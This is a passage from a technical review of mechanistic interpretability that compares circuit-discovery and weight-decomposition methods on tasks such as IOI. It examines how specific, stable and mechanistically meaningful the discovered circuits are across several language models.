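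If removing the circuit for addition lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing the circuits for other tasks lowers it by 20 points on average, the gap is 40 points. A gap of zero means that removing a task's own circuit lowers accuracy on that task no more than removing another task's circuit does on average.

Li and Subramani ran the experiment once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the parts, and once with the individual neurons inside the MLP layers.

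| Parts | Method | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components recur from one example to the next but are barely specific to their task. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific, but few of the same neurons recur. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros.

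Contrastive pairs should cancel out the computation the two prompts share, but they still lead to circuits with little specificity because the pairs affect only the components' scores. An MLP layer may score highly because one of the many things it does differs between the two prompts. When researchers then remove the layer, they also remove everything else it does.

Some of the overlap was almost unavoidable. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP layers, and EAP-IG usually filled more than 20 of the 24 places in an example's circuit with them. Two circuits that each contain 23 of the 26 layers must share at least 20. Three of the six tasks also used the same kind of corruption, which reordered the answer options so that a different letter became correct. These input pairs may mostly identify how the model chooses a letter.

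These explanations don't account for all the results. In the Llama and Qwen models, circuits for different tasks overlapped by less than half, and the gaps under EAP-IG were still between −0.6 and 2.7 points. With RelP, the gaps were about 13 points in both Gemma models and close to zero in the other three models. However, removing RelP's component circuits did only slightly more damage than removing random components of the same kinds, which leaves little room for a gap.

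The scoring method also affected the circuits more than it should. For the same task, circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 average between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Excluding the shared components doesn't necessarily leave a circuit specific to one task. For most tasks, removing only the components that belonged to one circuit and not another damaged other tasks at least as much as the intended one. Addition was an exception, losing 95% of its accuracy when its exclusive components were removed, compared with 25% for the other tasks.

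Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, which behaved much like neurons. On IOI, removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick the name vary from prompt to prompt. This fits well with the work on prompt-specific circuits.

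Even the specific circuits aren't completely separate. On four of the tasks in Gemma-2-2B, removing another task's neurons or features still reduced a task's accuracy by 26% to 31%. The study doesn't cover multi-step tasks or larger models, which might have more room for separate circuits.

### Are the parts from a gradient decomposition more specific?

Gradient decompositions are trained to be somewhat selective. For example, L3D's limit on coefficients favours directions that matter a lot on a few samples. A direction can also include a small part of an MLP layer, which avoids having to remove the whole layer.

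Samples that share a direction don't necessarily share a behaviour. Two samples with the same next word can have similar gradients even if the model predicted that word in different ways, and many of L3D's subnetworks seem to correspond to a particular word or phrase.

Rosser's atoms tend to follow the type of task or the format of the response. Bulleted and numbered lists have separate atoms, which Rosser takes as a sign that the model uses different weights for them. That may be right, but the gradients would differ even if the model used the same weights for both, because one kind of document trains it to produce bullets and the other numbers. Rosser also notes that the training data consisted of instructions and responses, and more natural text might give different atoms.

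The number of components affects which samples the decomposition groups together as one behaviour. Suppose behaviour A has two versions, A1 and A2, whose gradients have length 1 and lie 60° apart. Behaviour B has a gradient of length 1 at right angles to both. The decomposition has two components, and each sample can use only one. It can either give A1 and A2 a component each and leave out B, or use one component halfway between A1 and A2 and the other for B. The table gives the average squared error.

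| Share of samples (A1, A2, B) | Split A, leave out B | Merge A, keep B |
|---|---|---|
| A third each | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.10 | 0.23 |

With two components, if the two parts of A and B are all equally common, merging the parts of A gives the lower error. If B is rare, splitting A and ignoring B gives the lower error. With a third component, the decomposition can represent all three perfectly. The model is the same each time, but A counts as one behaviour or two depending on the data and the number of components.

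Something like this may explain why Rosser found duplicate atoms for correcting grammar and for writing code. Rosser suggests the duplicates could reflect sentences of different complexity or different families of programming languages. Matena and Raffel's components also became more specific as they added more. But adding components doesn't always have this effect. When Li and Subramani used sparse autoencoders with four times as many features on three tasks, consistency stayed the same on two and fell slightly on the third.

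With contrastive pairs, a person chooses the boundaries of the behaviour. This avoids arbitrary splits, but the model's computation may not be divided along the same boundaries, as the variants of IOI and entity binding show.

### Tests on other behaviours

A component that is selective on the data used to find it may still affect other behaviours when someone changes the weights. Chrisman and colleagues checked for such side effects in their toy models but not in the language model. In the toy models, moderate steps mostly changed the intended output. Matena and Raffel compared each component's strongest examples with random ones. This comparison shows that the effects are concentrated, but it does not show which other behaviours they affect.

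Rosser's steering experiments tested each behaviour on 100 questions, of which about 60 invited the behaviour and about 40 were neutral controls. The results combine the two groups. At the strongest setting of the atom for bulleted lists, 94 responses contained lists, so even if every inviting question got one, at least 34 or so of the neutral questions did too. The atom therefore produces lists almost everywhere at that setting, whether or not they suit the question. Strengthening the atom for asking for missing input also made the model wordier, and Rosser suspects that this atom partly controls how terse the model is.

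Saadatinia and colleagues tested how their contrastive circuits affected general ability. With strong steering, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell from 46% to 43% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 23.6% to 22.0% on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. They conclude that the effect "stays confined to the target behavior". The scores suggest that steering caused little general damage, but the two tests don't measure whether a vector against toxicity also changes other behaviours, such as how often the model agrees with the user.

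Spectral Circuit Analysis comes closest to a full test, because Zhang and colleagues measured each group of components on all twelve tasks and found several unintended effects. For L3D and Gradient Atoms, an equivalent test would be to move the weights along every component, measure every behaviour each time, and compare the results with those from random directions of the same length. Neither Chrisman and colleagues nor Rosser reports such a test. Rosser had detectors for five behaviours but used each only on the responses for the corresponding atom.

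Researchers should also test whether L3D's directions are consistent across examples of the same task. As with Li and Subramani's neurons, each direction may be quite specific, but different examples may use different directions. To find out, researchers could take the prompts for a task such as IOI and count how often the same subnetworks have the most impact.

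## What does a discovered circuit say about how the model works?

If attribution patching gives a head a high score on the sentence about Mary and John, that is evidence that the head's activation differs between the two prompts and that the difference affects Mary's lead over John. The score doesn't show what the head computes, so Wang and colleagues had to examine where each head attended and what it wrote before calling any of them a name mover. The circuit can also omit parts that work the same way on both prompts, even if the model would fail without them.

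A subnetwork from L3D supports a different claim, that the model's output on some inputs is especially sensitive to moving the weights in one direction. Saying that such a direction makes the model predict "you" after "Thank" describes an input and an output but leaves the steps between them unknown.

A mechanism would include those steps. Researchers often speak of "the" circuit for a task as if they had found its mechanism. If they had, changing details unrelated to the behaviour, such as the order in which an algorithm tests components, should lead to the same circuit, or at least one that works the same way.

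### How much does a circuit depend on the search?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran EAP-IG on IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than, in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They made 100 datasets by resampling the original prompts, found a circuit for each, and measured the overlap between pairs of circuits (the number of connections they share divided by the number found in either). The overlap averaged 0.56 when they resampled the prompts and 0.80 when they paraphrased them instead.

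Part of the variation comes from the model itself, because a connection matters more on some prompts than on others. When the researchers measured effects exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was typically about half its average. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average, so a ranking based on a limited number of prompts can easily change.

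They also kept the data fixed and compared seven configurations of the search in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The configurations differed in how they estimated effects and combined scores across prompts, and in which replacement activations they used. The lowest overlap with the median circuit of the seven was 0.086 on Greater-Than and 0.071 on IOI.

The circuits were tiny, so these figures come from very few connections. On Greater-Than, the two circuits had 10 and 28 connections and must have shared three. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the overlap would have been only 0.36. On IOI, the circuits had 9 and 6 connections and shared one. The IOI circuits' top prediction also differed from the full model's on about 70% of prompts or more, so both failed to reproduce the model's behaviour and are hardly rival explanations of it. The Greater-Than result is better evidence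 because both of its circuits matched the model on about 80% of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues found what one would expect if several circuits explained the behaviour equally well, but they caution that better estimates or more data might remove some of the instability.

### Rival circuits that work

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for different circuits that perform the same task. Their method learns which connections in GPT-2 Small to keep, sets the signals along all the others to zero, and penalizes the reuse of connections from circuits it has already found.

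On IOI, it found two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt, but they shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. That is roughly twice the 46 or so connections that two random circuits of these sizes would share, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. On eight other tasks, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

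The penalty made less difference than one might expect. In 20 searches without it, each starting from different random values, 6,560 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 20 appeared in every circuit. With the penalty, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit and 11 appeared in every circuit.

The circuits from different searches share a very small part that accounts for much of their performance. When the researchers reduced the circuits to 11 shared connections, these still got over 90% of IOI prompts right. By comparison, 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them. This overlap is evidence against Chen and colleagues' argument that the searches don't converge on a common core.

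They then shrank the circuit to three connections, which got 86.7% right. These connections run from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. This head is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which lower Mary's score in the full model.

A head that works against the right answer may still produce it by lowering the wrong answer's score even more. This explanation isn't from Chen and colleagues' paper. In the small circuit, the head receives information about which words to copy but none about where to attend, so it should attend equally to every token. It would then lower each name's score in proportion to how often the name occurs. John occurs twice and Mary once, so Mary would end up with the higher score. If this is right, the circuit solves IOI by counting names, which isn't how the full model does it. A circuit can reproduce most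 of a model's answers while using a different mechanism.

None of the three connections is strictly necessary. When the researchers banned all three, they found no circuit that got more than 80% of IOI prompts right. But they found good circuits when they searched separately on prompts with each name order, which fits Franco and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 Small's circuits differ by name order.

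Chen and colleagues found that other methods also depend on arbitrary choices. ACDC tests the heads within a layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. When they shuffled that order, the circuits averaged 353 connections, and 174 connections appeared in every run. When they used zeros instead of activations from a corrupted prompt, the circuits averaged 2,195 connections, and 302 appeared in every run. EAP's circuits changed when the researchers replaced only the names in the prompts.

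How much the circuits vary also depends on what they have to reproduce. With Edge Pruning, another search method, the lowest overlap between IOI circuits was 0.34 when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, and 0.06 when they only had to get the task right. Far fewer circuits can match all of the model's predictions than can rank two names correctly.

### Would two analysts give the same explanation?

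Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asks what this variation would mean for a regulator. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems, and Mahale asks whether two competent analysts would describe a system the same way if they used the same tool with different but reasonable settings.

The study tests one task, IOI, on GPT-2 Small only. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance, then varied seven choices, including the search method, the replacement activations, the metric and the prompts. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A program turned each circuit into a standard statement about which layers mattered most and how widely the behaviour was distributed.

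Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) was that the behaviour comes from many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common (28%) was that it comes from a few components, mainly in late layers.

The median overlap between circuits was 4%, but this figure is misleading because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. By Mahale's counts, about 47% of the pairs differed in size by a factor of at least 25, so they couldn't have overlapped by more than 4% even if the smaller circuit had been entirely inside the larger one.

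Mahale's comparisons at a fixed size are more informative. Among discovered circuits of the same size, the statement differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the search does find something. But this advantage comes from circuits with up to 200 connections. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, the statements were more consistent for random circuits than for discovered ones, probably because a random circuit that large touches nearly every component and so always gets the same description. Above 2,000 connections, the statement never varied for either kind.

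### Different connections, same computation?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the main reply to these worries, accepts that searches return different circuits but argues that the differences often don't matter.

The researchers used a copying task in which the model is given a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to predict the next word. The rule was the same in every prompt, but some prompts used rare words and others common ones. The researchers ran ACDC three times on each of four bands of word frequency and on a mixture, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

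Circuits for different bands overlapped by 0.76 on average in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. Circuits for the same band overlapped by only 0.01 to 0.03 more. A researcher who looked only at the connections might conclude that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

To test this, the researchers took the connections found in all five conditions and added those found for only one band. If the added connections were specialized, they should have helped mostly with words from that band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.76 on their own band and by 0.73 on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. In the smallest model, 81% carried over.

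Most of the added connections aren't essential either. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that those found in all five lacked. Repeated runs on the same band gave a similar result. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three runs, but each circuit did about as well on the other runs' prompts as on its own.

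To check whether the test can find specialization, the researchers also trained small transformers to use two separate mechanisms. The model had to copy a word from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table after another. In six models, switching off the later attention layers damaged only the copying, and switching off the later MLP layers damaged only the memorized answers. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on one rule, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

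The evidence that all the word-frequency circuits carry out the same computation is weaker in other respects. ACDC keeps or removes a connection at every token position at once, so it could miss cases where two circuits use the same connection at different positions. In another test, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last token with one from a prompt in a different band, and the model almost always gave the other prompt's answer. But this worked best in late layers, where the model has already computed the answer. The test shows that the model stores the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but the model could still compute it differently for each.

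One difference is that all five models settle on the answer later when the words are rare. The delay is about 6% of the network's depth in the smallest model and 29% in the largest, and the researchers don't know why. They can rule out large differences in which connections the task needs, but the processing isn't identical.

### Do these results conflict?

The four studies agree that a single run doesn't identify a unique circuit, but they disagree about whether different circuits represent different mechanisms. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes its low-overlap circuits as distinct mechanisms, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns against inferring distinct mechanisms from low overlap, though Jingcheng Niu worked on both papers.

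The studies changed different things and used different standards of success, so their overlaps aren't directly comparable:

| Study | What changed | Overlap | How well the circuits worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Sample of prompts | 0.56 on average | Top prediction differed from the model's on 44% of prompts |
| Chen and colleagues | Connections the search could reuse without a penalty | 0.04 for two IOI circuits | Right name ahead on every prompt |
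| Mahale | Method, metric, prompts and more | Median of 0.04 | Right on 51% to 95% of prompts, depending on size |
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | How common the words were | 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model | At least 80% of the model's accuracy, except in the smallest model |

A circuit's accuracy also depends on what replaces the activations outside it. Chen and colleagues mostly set these to zero, so the circuit has to do the task alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* replaces them with activations from a corrupted prompt, which still carry much of the general processing. When zeros were used instead, the circuits in its three largest models fell to near-chance accuracy. However, Chen and colleagues' circuits only had to choose between two names, while the copying circuits had to pick one word from the whole vocabulary.

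Mahale tests the reply by checking whether pairs of circuits get the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, only slightly more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Many of the circuits had only 10 connections and were barely better than guessing, so there was little behaviour to compare. For accurate circuits, kappa depends on the few prompts they get wrong. If two circuits are each right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 90.5% of prompts but have a kappa of zero. They could still use the same mechanism and differ only in small errors caused by removing the rest of the model.

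The same arithmetic weakens one piece of evidence on the other side. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, pairs of circuits from the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. Given their accuracies, the circuits would agree on about 77% to 91% even if their errors were unrelated. The tests of whether connections help with other words are much better evidence.

The studies therefore contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Circuits with different connections don't necessarily use different mechanisms. Equal accuracy also doesn't show that a circuit works the way the full model does. The three-connection IOI circuit, for example, probably reaches the right answer by a method that the full model doesn't use.

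Some evaluations can hide the problem because they keep every outgoing connection from each selected component, including connections the search rejected. When *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* added these extra connections to the ones common to all five conditions, accuracy rose by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. A faithful set of heads may therefore be little evidence that the connections between them are right.

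### What a certified circuit guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, tackle one source of instability, the choice of examples. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Make many smaller datasets by deleting each example with probability p.
2. Run the search on each one.
3. Keep a component if the search almost always includes it, and rule it out if the search almost always excludes it. Leave the remaining components undecided and out of the circuit.

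If "almost always" means more than a share τ of the runs, the decisions to keep or exclude components hold for any change of up to r examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

A change can add, remove or replace an example. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the researchers' default for images, r is 1. Raising p to 0.9 gives r = 5, and raising it to 0.99 gives r = 59, but the search then uses only 1% of the examples each time. The researchers estimate the shares from 1,000 runs and state the guarantee with 99.9% confidence.

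The guarantee applies to the whole procedure, so the certified components keep their status if someone edits the dataset and repeats all three steps. A single run of the original search could still give a different answer.

Discarding the undecided components also made the circuits smaller. In GPT-2 Small, with EAP-IG as the search method, certified and ordinary circuits both had perfect accuracy, but the certified ones had 58% fewer connections on IOI and 75% fewer on Greater-Than.

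But a stable circuit isn't necessarily faithful, unique or even useful. The guarantee covers only changes to the examples, not changes to the metric, search method, kind of replacement activation or circuit size. A consistent flaw in the search could also end up in a certified circuit, because it would affect every run.

On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually hard photographs, the full ResNet-101 classifier got 7% right, while the certified circuits averaged 94%. Anani and colleagues see this as a sign that the circuits capture the relevant concepts better. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. A circuit that gets 94% right where the model gets 7% also does not explain the model's answers to those images. The researchers warn against treating certified explanations as complete accounts of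 a model's behaviour.

### What a direction in the weights explains

Similar studies of L3D would be useful because its directions could also change with the data, random starting values or settings. Chrisman and colleagues raise two more basic doubts about what its subnetworks represent.

Their first doubt is about the "scaffolding" mentioned at the start, which every output needs. Whether or not it counts as a circuit, the decomposition has to include it, because its weights have gradients on every sample.

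Suppose a network has three weights, s, w₁ and w₂, all equal to 1, and its outputs are s × w₁ × x₁ and s × w₂ × x₂. Both outputs use s, which is scaffolding, while w₁ and w₂ are specific to one input each. Apart from a scaling factor, the gradient with respect to (s, w₁, w₂) is (1, 1, 0) when only the first input is on and (1, 0, 1) when only the second is.

With one coefficient per sample, L3D can reconstruct every gradient perfectly from the directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Each subnetwork then contains a copy of the scaffolding, and a small step along the first direction changes the second output half as much as the first output. With two coefficients per sample and three subnetworks, L3D can give s its own direction. The model is the same in both cases, but the settings determine whether the scaffolding appears as a separate part or as a piece of every part.

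The other doubt is whether researchers learn more from a subnetwork than from the feature it computes. If they learn only that subnetwork 59 matters after "Thank" and affects "you", they could probably have learned as much from a feature in the model's activations. The weights should add information about how the model computes the feature. Chrisman and colleagues showed this in their second toy model, where they recovered the network's table of coefficients from the subnetworks, but they didn't do anything similar for the language model.

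The sign of a direction is arbitrary. The user chooses the number of directions, so finding 100 subnetworks in an attention block isn't evidence that the block contains 100 mechanisms.

Even if every part has a clear label, the parts may not combine into an explanation. Researchers have reported failing to explain GPT-2 Small's forward passes by chaining together features from sparse autoencoders, though one failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't be done. L3D's directions differ from these features, but L3D has a similar gap because it doesn't show how one subnetwork's output becomes another's input.

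### From a circuit to a mechanism

The best evidence for a mechanism is a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. The counting explanation of the three-connection circuit predicts that the circuit should have no clear preference between the two names if a sentence mentions both twice. But when Wang and colleagues added a second mention of Mary, the full model still ranked Mary above John 77% of the time. Counting therefore can't be the model's whole method, even though it would give the right answer on every ordinary IOI prompt.

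The new inputs have to distinguish between explanations. More sentences from the same templates wouldn't, because in all of them the correct name is also the less frequent one. For an L3D subnetwork, a researcher could write down which unseen texts should activate it, including some that contain the usual phrase but need a different next word. If subnetwork 59 responds to every "Thank", whatever comes next, it may be detecting that word instead of predicting "you".

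Researchers should also state what they expect an intervention to do. "Removing this circuit damages the task" is a weak prediction, since removing a large enough part of the model would damage almost anything. Wang and colleagues tested a more specific prediction about the S-inhibition heads. If those heads pass on the repeated name's position, then swapping in the opposite position should make the model prefer John, and it did. The equivalent for L3D would be to state in advance which words a step along a direction should make more likely, less likely, or leave unchanged. A step of the same length in a random direction should not have these effects.

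Agreement between methods is most convincing when the methods are likely to make different mistakes. EAP and EAP-IG use the same prompts, metric and basic formula, so they may share errors. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found little sign of specialization by word frequency with either EAP-IG or ACDC, even though the two methods selected noticeably different connections, with overlaps of 0.28 to 0.60. The two results together are more convincing than either alone, though both methods used the same corrupted prompts.

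Agreement between patching and L3D would be still stronger evidence, because L3D doesn't need such prompts. The small transformers with a copying rule and a memorized table would be a good test of this. Researchers already know that copying depends on the later attention layers and the memorized answers on the later MLP layers, and patching recovers that division. L3D should find one set of directions mostly in the attention weights and another mostly in the MLP weights, and moving the weights along either set should change the answers under only one of the cues.
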